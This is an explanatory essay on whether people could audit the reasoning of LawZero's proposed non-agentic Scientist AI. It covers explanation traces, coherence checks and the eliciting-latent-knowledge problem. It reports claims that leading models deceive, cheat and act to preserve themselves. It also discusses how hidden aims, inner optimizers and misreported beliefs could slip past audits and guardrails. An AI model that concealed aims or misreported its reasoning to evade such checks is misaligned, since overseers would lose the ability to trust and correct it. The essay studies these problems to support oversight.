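# Could humans audit the reasoning of a non-agentic AI built on an explicit world model?

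## What is proposed and what an audit would have to show

A non-agentic AI is a system that answers questions and whose training does not push it towards any outcome in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero propose to build one called Scientist AI. It would explain its data with theories of cause and effect, written as statements that people can read, and answer questions with probabilities that follow from those theories. LawZero expects people to be able to check this system's reasoning far better than they can check the reasoning of today's language models. Its *Research* page describes the predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", but this is a forecast, because nobody has yet built the system at scale.

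An audit here means that people check, with tools if they need them, whether a system's reasoning is sound and free of hidden aims. Whether people could audit Scientist AI depends on how its design differs from a language model's and on what the auditors need to establish.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To train it, developers feed it passages from books and web pages. At each position a program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token the author actually wrote, computes a penalty from it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so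 that for a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ the total is

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Australia is" and the network gives 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney". If the passage's author wrote "Canberra", the training penalty is 0.36. If the author wrote "Sydney", the penalty is 1.61, and training adjusts the network to make "Sydney" more probable after similar text. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the author was right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, distinguishes the question of whether someone would say X from the question of whether X is true. Training on human text teaches a network to answer the first. The paper links this gap to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when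 its answers need not match it. For example, a network could correctly represent Canberra as the capital and still write "Sydney" when continuing a quiz answer sheet full of mistakes.

The same training explains why a language model has no separate store of beliefs to read. The penalty depends only on the output probabilities, so training does not force the network to store geography separately from English usage. Facts, phrasing and the habits of writers who want to persuade or entertain all end up in the same weights. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned about the cause of a disease has only the weights and the intermediate numbers the network computes from them, not a list of statements with their probabilities.

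A world model is whatever in a system represents how the world works, as distinct from how to answer a given question. A language model that continues chemistry textbooks well must have something of the kind, but it is implicit in the weights. An explicit world model consists of statements, equations or code that a person can read. Bengio and colleagues call the training of language models "model-free" because the network learns its predictions without formulating explicit hypotheses. They allow that language models may be good at proposing causal hypotheses when asked, since people often write about causes.

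After next-token training, developers train the network further on examples of instructions and good answers, and with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. Bengio and colleagues think a language model typically acquires goals during this later stage.

### The Scientist AI design

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he did so because of evidence that leading models deceive, cheat and act to preserve themselves. He compares the AI he wants to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. At its launch, LawZero (2025) described itself as a nonprofit with over 15 researchers, structured to insulate it from market and government pressure. It had US$30 million by then, as Hemmadi reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for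 AI safety research* (2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany.

The 2025 design has two parts, the first of which generates theories. Each theory is a causal model, or a piece of one. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its direct causes and a rule that gives its value from them. For example, a model of a lawn might have the variables "it rained", "the sprinkler ran" and "the grass is wet", with the first two as direct causes of the third. If nobody saw the sprinkler, "the sprinkler ran" is a latent variable, which is an unobserved variable included in the theory to explain what people do observe.

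The generator does not settle on a single theory. It produces theories in proportion to their posterior, the probability that each one has once the data are taken into account. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T),

where L(T) is the number of bits that it takes to write the theory down in some chosen language. The first factor favours short theories and the second favours theories that make the data probable. A theory ten bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times behind, and it draws level only if it makes the data 1,024 times more probable.

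The other part, which the 2025 paper calls the inference machine, is a neural network that answers questions; "inference network" is a plainer name for it. It receives a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y. Ideally that number is an average over all the theories, each weighted by its posterior:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over theories T.

Suppose two theories about a new drug are consistent with the data. The first has a posterior probability of 0.8 and implies a 5% chance of liver damage; the second has a posterior of 0.2 and implies a 60% chance. The average weighted by posterior probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 16%. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 5%, and Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a safety hazard in itself.

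Nobody can compute the sum exactly except for small questions. To find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, one has to weigh every other way the grass could have become wet, including causes the question doesn't mention. The inference network therefore learns to approximate the answer, in large part from synthetic examples generated by the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit in about a page of easily read code, but strong play takes a large neural network that is hard to read. The rules correspond to the world model, and the playing network to the inference network.

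When a document contains the sentence X, the system treats "someone wrote X" as the observed fact and the truth of X as a latent variable, one possible cause of the writing among others, such as the author's motives. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. If the method works, a thousand more pages claiming that the Earth is flat would change the system's estimates about the people who write them, but not its estimate of the Earth's shape.

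To keep goals out of the system, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aim to preserve only intelligence in full. The system outputs only probabilities. It is trained on a static dataset with an objective fixed in advance, so it gets no feedback on the effects of its answers in the world. It also carries no memory between queries. Each query goes to a fresh instance, and the same query gets the same answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could undo much of this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in, so whether the system is non-agentic also depends on how people run it.

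The proposed AI is meant to help scientists, help design safer advanced AI, and serve as a guardrail. A guardrail estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that the methods for sampling causal theories from a posterior had worked only on specialised theories, which were short enough to be generated by a network much smaller than those of frontier AI. How the methods would scale had yet to be shown. As an interim step they planned to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and to train the full system from scratch later. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that "much remains to be done". In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chip maker Nvidia, meant for training and evaluating core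 components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a Canadian magazine article of November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Non-agentic, model-based, transparent

Descriptions of Scientist AI tend to present three properties together: the system has no goals, it reasons from an explicit model, and people can see how it reasons. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

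A language model trained only to predict the next token is non-agentic in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because it fits the distribution of human text and has no preference among outcomes. But it has no explicit world model, and its workings are opaque.

A Go program that learns by playing against itself is model-based, because it uses the rules of the game, written as readable code, to generate its practice games. It is also goal-directed, because its training rewards winning. Even someone who fully understands the rules cannot tell from them why the network chose one move over another.

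A thermostat with the single rule "below 19 degrees, switch the heating on" is completely transparent. It has no model of how heat moves through a house, and it is slightly agentic because it acts on the world to bring about an outcome.

The absence of goals might remove one motive for a slanted account, but it does not make a system's reasoning readable. A system with an aim of its own could have reason to misrepresent its reasoning to serve that aim, while a system with none would err only through ignorance or poor approximation. Auditors can rely on this difference only if they have independent grounds for thinking that the system has no goals. If they accept its explanations because it is non-agentic, they cannot then cite those explanations as proof that it is non-agentic. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that if the network that estimates probabilities does pick up hidden preferences,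 the demand for explicit causal reasoning will make them harder to hide. On that reading, transparency is the backup for non-agency, so it has to work when non-agency has failed.

### Four tests of an audit

Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and a supervising system estimates a 2% probability that the patch opens a security hole. The system also provides an explanation trace, which lists the latent statements the estimate is supposed to rest on: "the patch changes only the format of the log files" (probability 0.97) and "no other program reads the log files" (0.90). An engineer has to decide whether to trust the 2% estimate.

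The account must first be **legible**, meaning that the engineer can read each statement and know what would make it true or false. "No other program reads the log files" is legible because she can check whether any other program does. A statement in ordinary words may still not be legible if the system uses those words differently, for instance if it counts as "log files" some files that no engineer would.

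The account must be **faithful**, meaning that it is what produced the answer. A plausible explanation written afterwards can be easy to read yet have played no part in producing the 2% estimate. One way to test for faithfulness is to change a listed statement and see whether the answer changes. If the system is told that three other programs read the log files and the estimate stays at 2%, the original statement did not affect the estimate.

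The account must be **complete**, meaning that nothing outside it affected the estimate. To test this, the engineer holds the listed statements fixed and changes something else. If the estimate jumps to 9% when the patch carries a different author's name, the name affected it and the account left that out. Completeness is much harder to establish than faithfulness because there are only a few listed statements to test, while an unlisted influence could be anything.

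The check must also be **tractable**, meaning that people can finish it in the time available. Checking two statements takes a few minutes, but a trace with forty thousand statements might satisfy every other test and still be useless to an engineer who must decide by noon.

Meeting some of these tests makes it harder to meet others. A full printout of a neural network's weights and every multiplication it performed is faithful and complete, but no one could understand it or finish reading it. A three-line summary is readable and short, but it is incomplete and may be unfaithful. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system give a summary first, then let a person or another AI ask for the justification of any part of it, and for the justification of that, as scientists do when they review one another's papers. This helps when the reader knows which parts to question, but it helps less when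 something that influenced the answer appears at no level of the explanation.

An account can pass all four tests and still be mistaken if the system reasoned openly from a false theory. An audit is useful partly because it gives people a chance to notice that the theory is false.

### How much is enough

How strictly an account has to meet the tests depends on what the auditors are after.

Even a partial account of the AI's reasoning is useful to auditors who want to find mistakes. A pharmacologist might read twenty traces and discover that one relies on a wrong figure for how fast the body clears a drug. That discovery helps even if the traces omit half of what influenced the answers. The statements need to be legible, and faithful enough that correcting one improves the answer. If auditors miss an error, the harm is roughly limited to the effects of that error.

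Finding hidden aims depends mostly on how complete the system's account of its reasoning is, because an unreported aim would lie in whatever the account leaves out. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence that there are no hidden aims. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. If an aim affects one answer in 10,000, an auditor who examines 100 answers at random has about a 1% chance of seeing an affected one. She would need to examine about 30,000 for a 95% chance, and she would still have to recognise it. LawZero's partial reply, in the summary of its 2026 safety argument, is that a system like Scientist AI could do serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. If that is right, auditors would have more than one bad answer to catch, but they would still have to see the pattern that connects them.

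Approving one decision falls somewhere in between. The engineer with the patch needs a complete account of this one answer, and needs it soon, but she does not need to understand the system's view of medicine or geopolitics. *AI Safety* (2026), which uses the same case of an agent that proposes a software patch, treats the estimate from Scientist AI as one component among several and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. At five minutes a check, reviewing 10,000 proposed actions a day would take more than 100 people working eight hours each. Any guardrail on a busy system will therefore decide most cases without human review. Trust in those decisions has to come from an earlier audit of the whole system, which brings back the harder problem of hidden aims.

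### What kinds of evidence exist

Direct evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers train a Scientist AI, plant a known error or a hidden aim in it, and give auditors a fixed time to find it. The researchers would then compare these auditors' success with that of auditors examining a language model with the same flaw. Nobody can run this experiment until a Scientist AI exists, so nearly all the evidence is indirect.

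*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), LawZero's revision of the design, argues formally that a predictor trained to approximate the posterior can forecast what agents will do without being an agent that selects its outputs to achieve goals. This argument bears on whether the system would have a hidden aim, but not on whether a person could follow its account of an answer. The argument holds only under its stated conditions, which someone would have to verify in the actual trained network.

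Small experiments address readability more directly. In some, programs learn causal models or short pieces of code from data; in others, neural networks have to pass their reasoning through concepts that people have named. These experiments can show whether people can understand a learned theory and whether the named parts mean what their names suggest, but only on problems vastly smaller than explaining the world.

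Tests on language models, the kind of system LawZero hopes to replace, are relevant to its design because the inference network would also be a large neural network. The statements in an explanation trace also resemble the chain of thought, the intermediate text that many language models write before an answer. If people find it hard to interpret a language model's internals, or if its written reasoning is a poor guide to its answers, LawZero has to explain why its design would do better.

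Studies of human checkers isolate the last step by giving people a model or an explanation and measuring whether they notice errors. Most of the models are simple, so failures are stronger evidence than successes. Someone who overlooks an error in a small model is unlikely to do better with a large one.

Finally, evidence comes from explicit models already in use, which people wrote by hand as equations, rules or code and others then inspected. These are the most legible models, because no part of them is stored in the weights of a neural network, and their human authors can usually say what a variable was supposed to mean. Their record is therefore likely to overstate how well humans could audit Scientist AI.

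## The argument that explicit causal theories would be readable

A machine would write Scientist AI's theories, so an auditor could not ask a human author what a variable was supposed to mean. Bengio and colleagues still expect people to be able to read the theories. In 2025 they argued that the pressures that make the theories accurate would also make them resemble those of human science. The 2026 design relies more on format. Every variable's name is a sentence, and the system can return some of those sentences with an answer.

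### Short theories and sparse graphs

The 2025 argument begins with the prior, which halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose a theory covers 20 statements, each either true or false. Someone could write it as a table that gives a probability for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of truth values. The table would need 1,048,575 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the others. Someone could instead list each statement's direct causes and give a rule for how its probability depends on them. If no statement has more than two direct causes, each rule needs at most four numbers, one for each combination of the causes' truth values. The whole theory then needs at most 80 numbers and a list of what causes what. When both versions fit the data equally well, the prior leaves the table with almost no probability.

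A causal graph is sparse if each variable in it has few direct causes. Sparseness lets a reader check one rule at a time. Someone who knows how sprinklers work can judge the rule for wet grass without understanding the rest of the garden model. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favour a world model made of many small mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible. A theory could include a neural network as one of its mechanisms by listing the network's weights, but they regard this as a last resort because the theory would be very long.

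Limited computing power should have the same effect. To score a theory, the system has to work out how probable the theory makes the data, and for some theories that takes too much computation. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but no realistic inference network could work out everything they imply for one. The system would therefore underestimate how well they explain the data, and would give more weight to a theory from chemistry, which is less general but needs less computation. For large biological systems, it would give theories from biology more weight than those from chemistry for the same reason. If this is right, the system would end up with concepts at the levels where human scientists work, since scientists can't do the full calculations either.

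Bengio and colleagues argue from the record of science that readable theories could compete with neural networks, which predict well but have weights that nobody can read. Scientists write their theories in mathematics and ordinary language, and these theories explain a great deal of data when paired with simulators or other tools for working out their consequences. Bengio and colleagues also propose giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses to score. They want to keep the system from missing good theories that people have already found, but this would also mean that people had written many of the candidates.

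These arguments give more reason to expect small, separable mechanisms than readable ones. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and a shorter theory can be harder to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest program for a task, for example, produce code that other programmers struggle to follow. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it. The scientific record is also a biased sample, because a theory that nobody could read would never have entered a textbook. The record shows that readable theories can predict well, but not that the best theory of a given subject is readable. For subjects where people have no good theory and fit a neural network to the data instead, Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach could be much more interpretable and predict at least as well. They base this claim on the advantages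 of causal structure and offer no experimental results.

### A compact world model and costly inference

Even if people could read every theory, they could not read the inference network, which answers questions, and Bengio and colleagues do not expect them to. Their argument depends on the readable theories holding most of the knowledge. They draw a comparison with Go, where a program that learns only from records of expert games has a limited supply of examples, while one that has the rules can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows. This is how AlphaGo came to play better than any human. By analogy, data about the world would only have to be sufficient to identify the right theories, which would then generate the examples that train the inference network.

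Physics has the same contrast between a compact model and inference that requires a lot of computation. Its equations are short enough that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine them, but predicting how a collection of molecules will interact takes computationally intensive simulations or large neural networks. Bengio and colleagues write that this pattern "seems generally true and probably has an explanation", so they are generalising from examples and have no proof.

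If this argument is right, auditors could divide their work. They would read the theories to judge whether the system's knowledge is sound, and test the network to see whether its answers match what the theories imply. On small questions, they could calculate the exact answer and compare it with the network's. But while the rules of Go describe one closed game, a world model for medicine, law and human motives would need so many mechanisms that a person might be able to read any one of them but not all of them.

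### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper, deals with scale by never writing the whole model down. The first step, called contextualization, turns the training data into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this kind of conversion a "truthification pipeline".

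Suppose a blogger writes that a compound is toxic. Scientist AI would train on a record such as "the author of this blog wrote on 3 May 2025 that the compound is toxic". As with Ptolemy's claim about the Sun, the record is true even if the claim is false, and the compound's toxicity remains a latent variable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes this as learning from human text by explaining it rather than imitating it.

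Contextualization treats most ordinary sources as communication acts, so it can represent even text that makes no claim. "Hello!" has no truth value, so it is recorded as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. The same method works for "Red is the best color" and for contested moral claims, since people who disagree about whether torture is wrong can agree about who said that it was.

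An auditor could therefore ask for the system's own estimate of whether the compound is toxic. However, outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the training data would be communication acts, so the system might rarely encounter plain factual statements and might not learn to treat them as questions about the world. The 2026 paper tries to prevent this by requiring training to include "x is true" among the possible explanations of any record that says someone claimed x. The network would then get practice at estimating the truth of claims in every subject that people write about.

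The paper assumes that this practice will be enough and proposes to test that assumption on an actual system. It also sets out requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm, so nobody yet knows how often the step would misclassify a claim as a measurement. An auditor who looked up the record could at least spot such a mistake, because the record's wording shows whether it is a claim or a measurement.

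### From readable theories to a sampled trace

In the 2026 paper, each valid statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", has its own true-or-false variable, called a statement-variable. The statement is the variable's name, so a theory could not consist of symbols that only the machine can interpret. This removes part of the language problem that the preference for short theories left open, although the machine might still use a sentence to mean something other than what people mean by it.

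A causal model gives each statement-variable v an equation,

v = f(direct causes of v, noise),

where the noise stands for chance. There is no end to the statements that a language can express, so nobody could list all the equations. The paper therefore treats a causal model as a program that would return the equation for any variable someone asked about.

In the 2025 design, a generator produces theories, or pieces of theories, and auditors could examine the leading ones. In the 2026 design, the posterior over causal models is a mathematical target that defines the probability a perfectly trained system would give to any statement. No part of the design writes out a full causal model, and people would read only a small sample of statements that bear on one question.

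Two components produce this sample. The Predictor, which is the 2026 name for the inference network, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It can do so in a single pass, which the paper likens to quick, intuitive human judgement. For a slower and more careful answer, it works with the Explainer, a trained generator that proposes latent statements relevant to the question, sometimes with a graph of how they depend on one another. For the toxic compound, the steps would be as follows:

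1. The Explainer proposes a latent statement, such as "the author has a motive to call the compound toxic".
2. The Predictor estimates the probability of this statement, and a random draw with that probability sets it to true or false.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability that the compound is toxic, given the value drawn.
4. The system repeats the draws, perhaps with other latent statements, and averages the estimates.

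The Explainer thus selects what to consider but has no influence on the Predictor's estimate of whether it is true. LawZero calls this "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator".

The system can then give the user the latent statements as an explanation trace. The 2026 paper compares a trace to a proof sketch. A good sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a conjecture than the conjecture alone would, and she can check the sketch step by step. The trace is also more closely tied to the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer is an average of estimates that depend on the listed statements. A chain of thought has no comparable arithmetic connecting its text to its conclusion. The listed statements therefore helped to produce the answer, but this would not be guaranteed if the Predictor answered in a single pass and the Explainer supplied statements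 only for the reader. An auditor would need to know which method the system had used.

### Checking a trace by hand

The blog post example is small enough to work out in full. Let T be "the compound is toxic", M be "the author has a motive to call it toxic whether or not it is", and W be "the author posted that it is toxic". She might have such a motive if she works for a company that sells a rival product. The figures in this example are invented.

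Before the post appears, T has a probability of 0.2 and M a probability of 0.3, and neither affects the other. The probability that the author writes the post is 0.9 if the compound is toxic and she has a motive, 0.6 if it is toxic and she has none, 0.5 if she has a motive and it is not toxic, and 0.05 if neither is true. Multiplying gives the probability of each case together with the post:

| Toxic? | Motive? | Probability before the post | Probability of the post in this case | Product |
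|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Yes | No | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.084 |
| No | Yes | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
| No | No | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

The products add up to 0.286, which is the probability that the post appears at all. Once it has appeared, the probability of a statement is the share of this total that comes from the rows where the statement is true:

P(T | W) = (0.054 + 0.084) / 0.286 ≈ 0.48

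P(M | W) = (0.054 + 0.120) / 0.286 ≈ 0.61

If the author has no motive, only the rows with no motive apply, and the probability that the compound is toxic is 0.084 / 0.112 = 0.75. If she has a motive, the probability is 0.054 / 0.174 ≈ 0.31. The post is weaker evidence of toxicity when she has a motive because the motive partly explains why she wrote it.

An auditor would not see this table. She would see the answer, 0.48, and a trace that lists the motive with a probability of 0.61. She could then ask the Predictor how probable toxicity is with the motive and without it, and it would return 0.31 and 0.75. By the law of total probability, the answer has to be the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each case:

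P(T | W) = P(M | W) × P(T | W, M) + P(not M | W) × P(T | W, not M)

= 0.61 × 0.31 + 0.39 × 0.75 ≈ 0.48.

The figures are consistent, and she has confirmed this with a pocket calculator, without knowing anything about the network. An answer of 0.20 would be even easier to recognize as wrong, whatever the probability of the motive, because an average of 0.31 and 0.75 can't be below 0.31. She would have to allow for small differences from her own figure, because the system averages random draws. With 100 draws, the result would typically be within 0.02 or 0.03 of 0.48.

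*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies the same law to the probability judgements of frontier language models and explains why a failure would matter. If a predictor violates the law, its answers depend on how someone breaks the question down. An auditor could then get a reassuring or an alarming answer from the same system by choosing which latent statement to ask about.

Coherent figures can still be wrong. Suppose the system had started with a probability of 0.05 for the motive instead of 0.3. After the post, the probability of a motive would be 0.16, and the answer would be 0.68. The probabilities of toxicity with and without a motive would still be 0.31 and 0.75, and the figures would still add up (0.16 × 0.31 + 0.84 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68). An auditor can't tell from the arithmetic whether 0.48 or 0.68 is the better estimate.

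The auditor can still use the trace to decide what to investigate. The two versions differ only in the probability they give to the author having a motive, and she can look for a motive without being a toxicologist. If she learns that the author works for a competitor, she can add this to the question, and both versions should then answer 0.31. If the answer stays at 0.48, the motive did not affect it in the way the trace implied.

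The check depends on the Explainer proposing the motive. The Predictor could have returned 0.48 without any mention of the motive, since that is the correct probability given the post alone. The auditor would then have had the correct number but no indication that the author's employer mattered.

### Why an unsupported conclusion should cost something in training

Suppose a badly trained system reports that the author almost certainly has no motive, with P(M | W) at 0.05. It keeps the figures of 0.31 and 0.75 for the probability of toxicity with and without a motive, and concludes that the compound is probably safe, with a 0.20 probability of being toxic. The rationale sounds reasonable to a reader who doesn't check the arithmetic, but its premises imply a probability of toxicity of 0.05 × 0.31 + 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.73.

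The 2026 paper argues that training would penalize such a mismatch. It requires a training objective, J, that is zero only when the Predictor's answer to every question matches the posterior probability, and positive otherwise. Posterior probabilities always obey the law of total probability, so four figures that violate it cannot all be posterior probabilities. J is then positive, and training has an error to reduce. This works even if nobody knows which figure is wrong or whether the compound is toxic.

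The paper does not specify a formula for J. One simple penalty would be the squared difference between the stated answer and the implied one. Here that would be (0.73 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.28, while for the coherent figures in the worked example it would be close to zero.

Training might close the gap by raising the conclusion to 0.73, as LawZero wants, but it might instead distort the premises to fit the conclusion. To keep the conclusion at 0.20 and the probability of a motive to lie at 0.05, the network would have to lower the probability that the compound is toxic if the poster has no such motive from 0.75 to about 0.19. That is slightly less than the 0.2 probability of toxicity before anyone posted anything. The trace would then imply that a warning from someone with no motive to lie is no evidence of danger.

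A reader might notice that this is odd. The same network would also have to explain many other records in which people with nothing to gain reported hazards and measurements later confirmed them. If it treated all such reports as worthless, it would explain those records badly and incur a training penalty. It could make an exception for this one compound, but describing the exception would take extra bits, which would lower its prior probability. LawZero argues that a chain of reasoning cannot be plausible at every step and wrong in its conclusion without raising the training penalty somewhere.

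A network might give ordinary words private meanings, so that "motive" in a trace meant something other than a motive. The 2026 paper answers that the words naming a latent statement are the same ones people use when they talk about motives. A latent statement has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions from many authors, and one with a private meaning would explain less of this material and take more bits to encode. The paper presents this as a reason to expect words to keep their meanings, and proposes to test it with pairs of questions that differ in one respect. An auditor could check that "the compound is poisonous" and a French translation get nearly the same probability as "the compound is toxic", and that "the compound is not toxic" gets the remaining 0.52.

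The penalty's effect depends on which questions come up in training. If the objective averages over a vast number of questions, a contradiction confined to a few rare ones would barely change it. The paper therefore requires that questions about harm make up a minimum share of training, but it leaves the designers to set that minimum.

If the penalty works as intended, it would help auditors look for hidden aims as well as errors. The 2026 paper predicts that an aim that can be put into words would show up in sampled traces, and that hiding an aim behind false explanations would make the system's probabilities inconsistent. It acknowledges this does not fully solve ELK, because the network might hold beliefs that no statement expresses.

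### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, known as guaranteed safe AI, as an earlier argument for using model-based learning to obtain safety guarantees. That proposal also relies on an explicit world model that people can inspect, but they would inspect it for a different purpose.

A guarantee derived from a world model covers only what the model describes. Suppose engineers prove that a controller will never let a chemical tank overflow, but their model of the plant omits a corroded valve. The tank may still overflow because of that valve, even if the proof is flawless. Before relying on the guarantee, people have to read the model and look for what it omits, which is feasible for one plant but much harder for a system that acts in the world at large.

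Scientist AI in its 2025 form might have supplied candidate models for people to inspect in this way. The 2026 version has no complete written model to inspect. Its safety theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, which a reader cannot check by examining a description of the plant. She can ask about the tank and read the resulting trace, but she can notice that it omits the valve only if she already knows the valve is there.

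## What the design leaves opaque

An explanation trace consists of statements that people can read and probabilities that a neural network supplies. The theoretical objections to Scientist AI concern both. Nobody can follow how the network computes a probability, and the reported figure might not match the network's internal representation. The words in a statement might not have their usual meaning, and the best theory of a subject might rest on ideas that people have no words for.

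### A sum too long to check

In the blog post example, an auditor with the full table could confirm the answer of 0.48 by adding up four rows, because only two facts were hidden. A realistic version would have many more hidden facts, such as whether the author misread a study, whether the study used a contaminated sample, or whether she confused two compounds with similar names. Forty more yes-or-no facts like these would split each row into 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that processed a billion cases a second would need more than an hour to process the table. With another forty facts, it would need about 150 million years.

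The structure of a causal graph sometimes allows a shortcut. If the hidden statements form a chain, each depending only on the one before it, a program can eliminate them one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the chain's length. The shortcut fails when many causes affect the same outcome, as they do here. Once the post has appeared, evidence that the author misread a study makes it less likely that she was lying, so the program has to consider the explanations together.

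Bengio and colleagues chose amortized inference, in which the network does most of the computation during training and then estimates the answer to a new question in one pass. An established alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves at random among the possible combinations and spends more time on the probable ones. They judged that it can be very slow and inaccurate, partly because the random walk cannot easily get from one good explanation to a very different one.

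The network's answer does not come from a table that anyone could inspect. Bengio and colleagues accept that its answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the network to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on quick intuition, which the physicist may be unable to put into words.

An auditor who inspected the network's weights would have no reason to expect them to be easier to read than a language model's. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that a well-trained Predictor could use the same network architectures as a language model and would retain enough information to reproduce its next-token probabilities.

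The opacity also affects the readable theories of the 2025 design, because Bengio and colleagues expect that at scale the inference network itself may have to estimate how probable each theory makes the data. An auditor could then read a theory in plain words but would have to trust the network's weighting of it. If the network underestimated how well a theory explained the data, that theory would rank lower, and the auditor might never see it. The system might also fail to find a good theory at all. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, where the searcher can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

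The proposed remedy for unreadable answers is to let users keep asking for more detail. Suppose the auditor wants to know why the compound has a 0.75 probability of being toxic if the author has no motive. The Explainer might propose the statement "the author had read the safety study". The Predictor would then give the probability that the statement is true, and the probability of toxicity if it is true and if it is false. The auditor could check that the two toxicity probabilities, weighted by how likely the statement is to be true or false, average to 0.75, and then ask about each figure in turn.

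Each time the auditor questions an unexplained number, she gets three others in its place. After five rounds of questioning every number, she would have 243 unexplained numbers, all from the network. The questioning is useful when it reaches a number she can check against something outside the system, such as a laboratory measurement. It can therefore help her find mistakes, but it can't show that nothing else influenced the answer.

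*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also tries to limit the damage from poor approximation through a standard it calls epistemic caution. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails this standard if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the true posterior is below 0.90, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The paper proves that the share of users' questions that lead to such failures falls towards zero as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers to those questions converge to the posterior, and a sceptic would mainly doubt that assumption. The paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions. Auditors could not list these questions, because they would need the exact posterior to recognise them.

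### Coherence and latent knowledge

Suppose the author of the blog post has no motive to lie, but the Predictor reports a 0.9 probability that she has one. With the earlier figures, the coherent probability that the compound is toxic is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.35. A reader would conclude that the author is probably biased and the compound is probably safe.

The figure of 0.9 could be wrong because the data are misleading, for example if the author shares a name with someone who works for a competitor. The posterior is then wrong, but a Predictor that reports it is still honest in the 2026 paper's sense, which requires answers to be calibrated and free of strategy but not always correct. The figure could also be wrong because the network reports 0.9 even though it internally represents that the author has no motive, and the trace would look the same in both cases.

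This second possibility is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond, the AI may correctly predict that footage while representing internally that the diamond is gone.

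The developers train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" using cases where they know the answer. It could learn to report what it represents about the diamond, or what a person watching the camera footage would believe. Both strategies give the right answers in training. They give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and the developers can't provide reliable answers for those cases.

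The author's motive raises the same difficulty. Scientist AI's data might include her posts, her employment record and her denials, but not the motive itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* lists people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things no one can observe directly. A perfectly trained Predictor would still give the posterior probability of a motive. But an imperfectly trained one might learn to output the motive a careful human reader would infer, even if other parts of the network contained a more accurate estimate.

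The paper's partial answer is that the latent statements feed into the final prediction, so any belief that the network can put into words can enter the trace. The paper acknowledges that beliefs no statement can express may be unable to enter it. The most worrying case is an inner optimizer, a process within the network's weights that pursues its own aim. It might generally give coherent explanations while shifting the answers that matter for safety.

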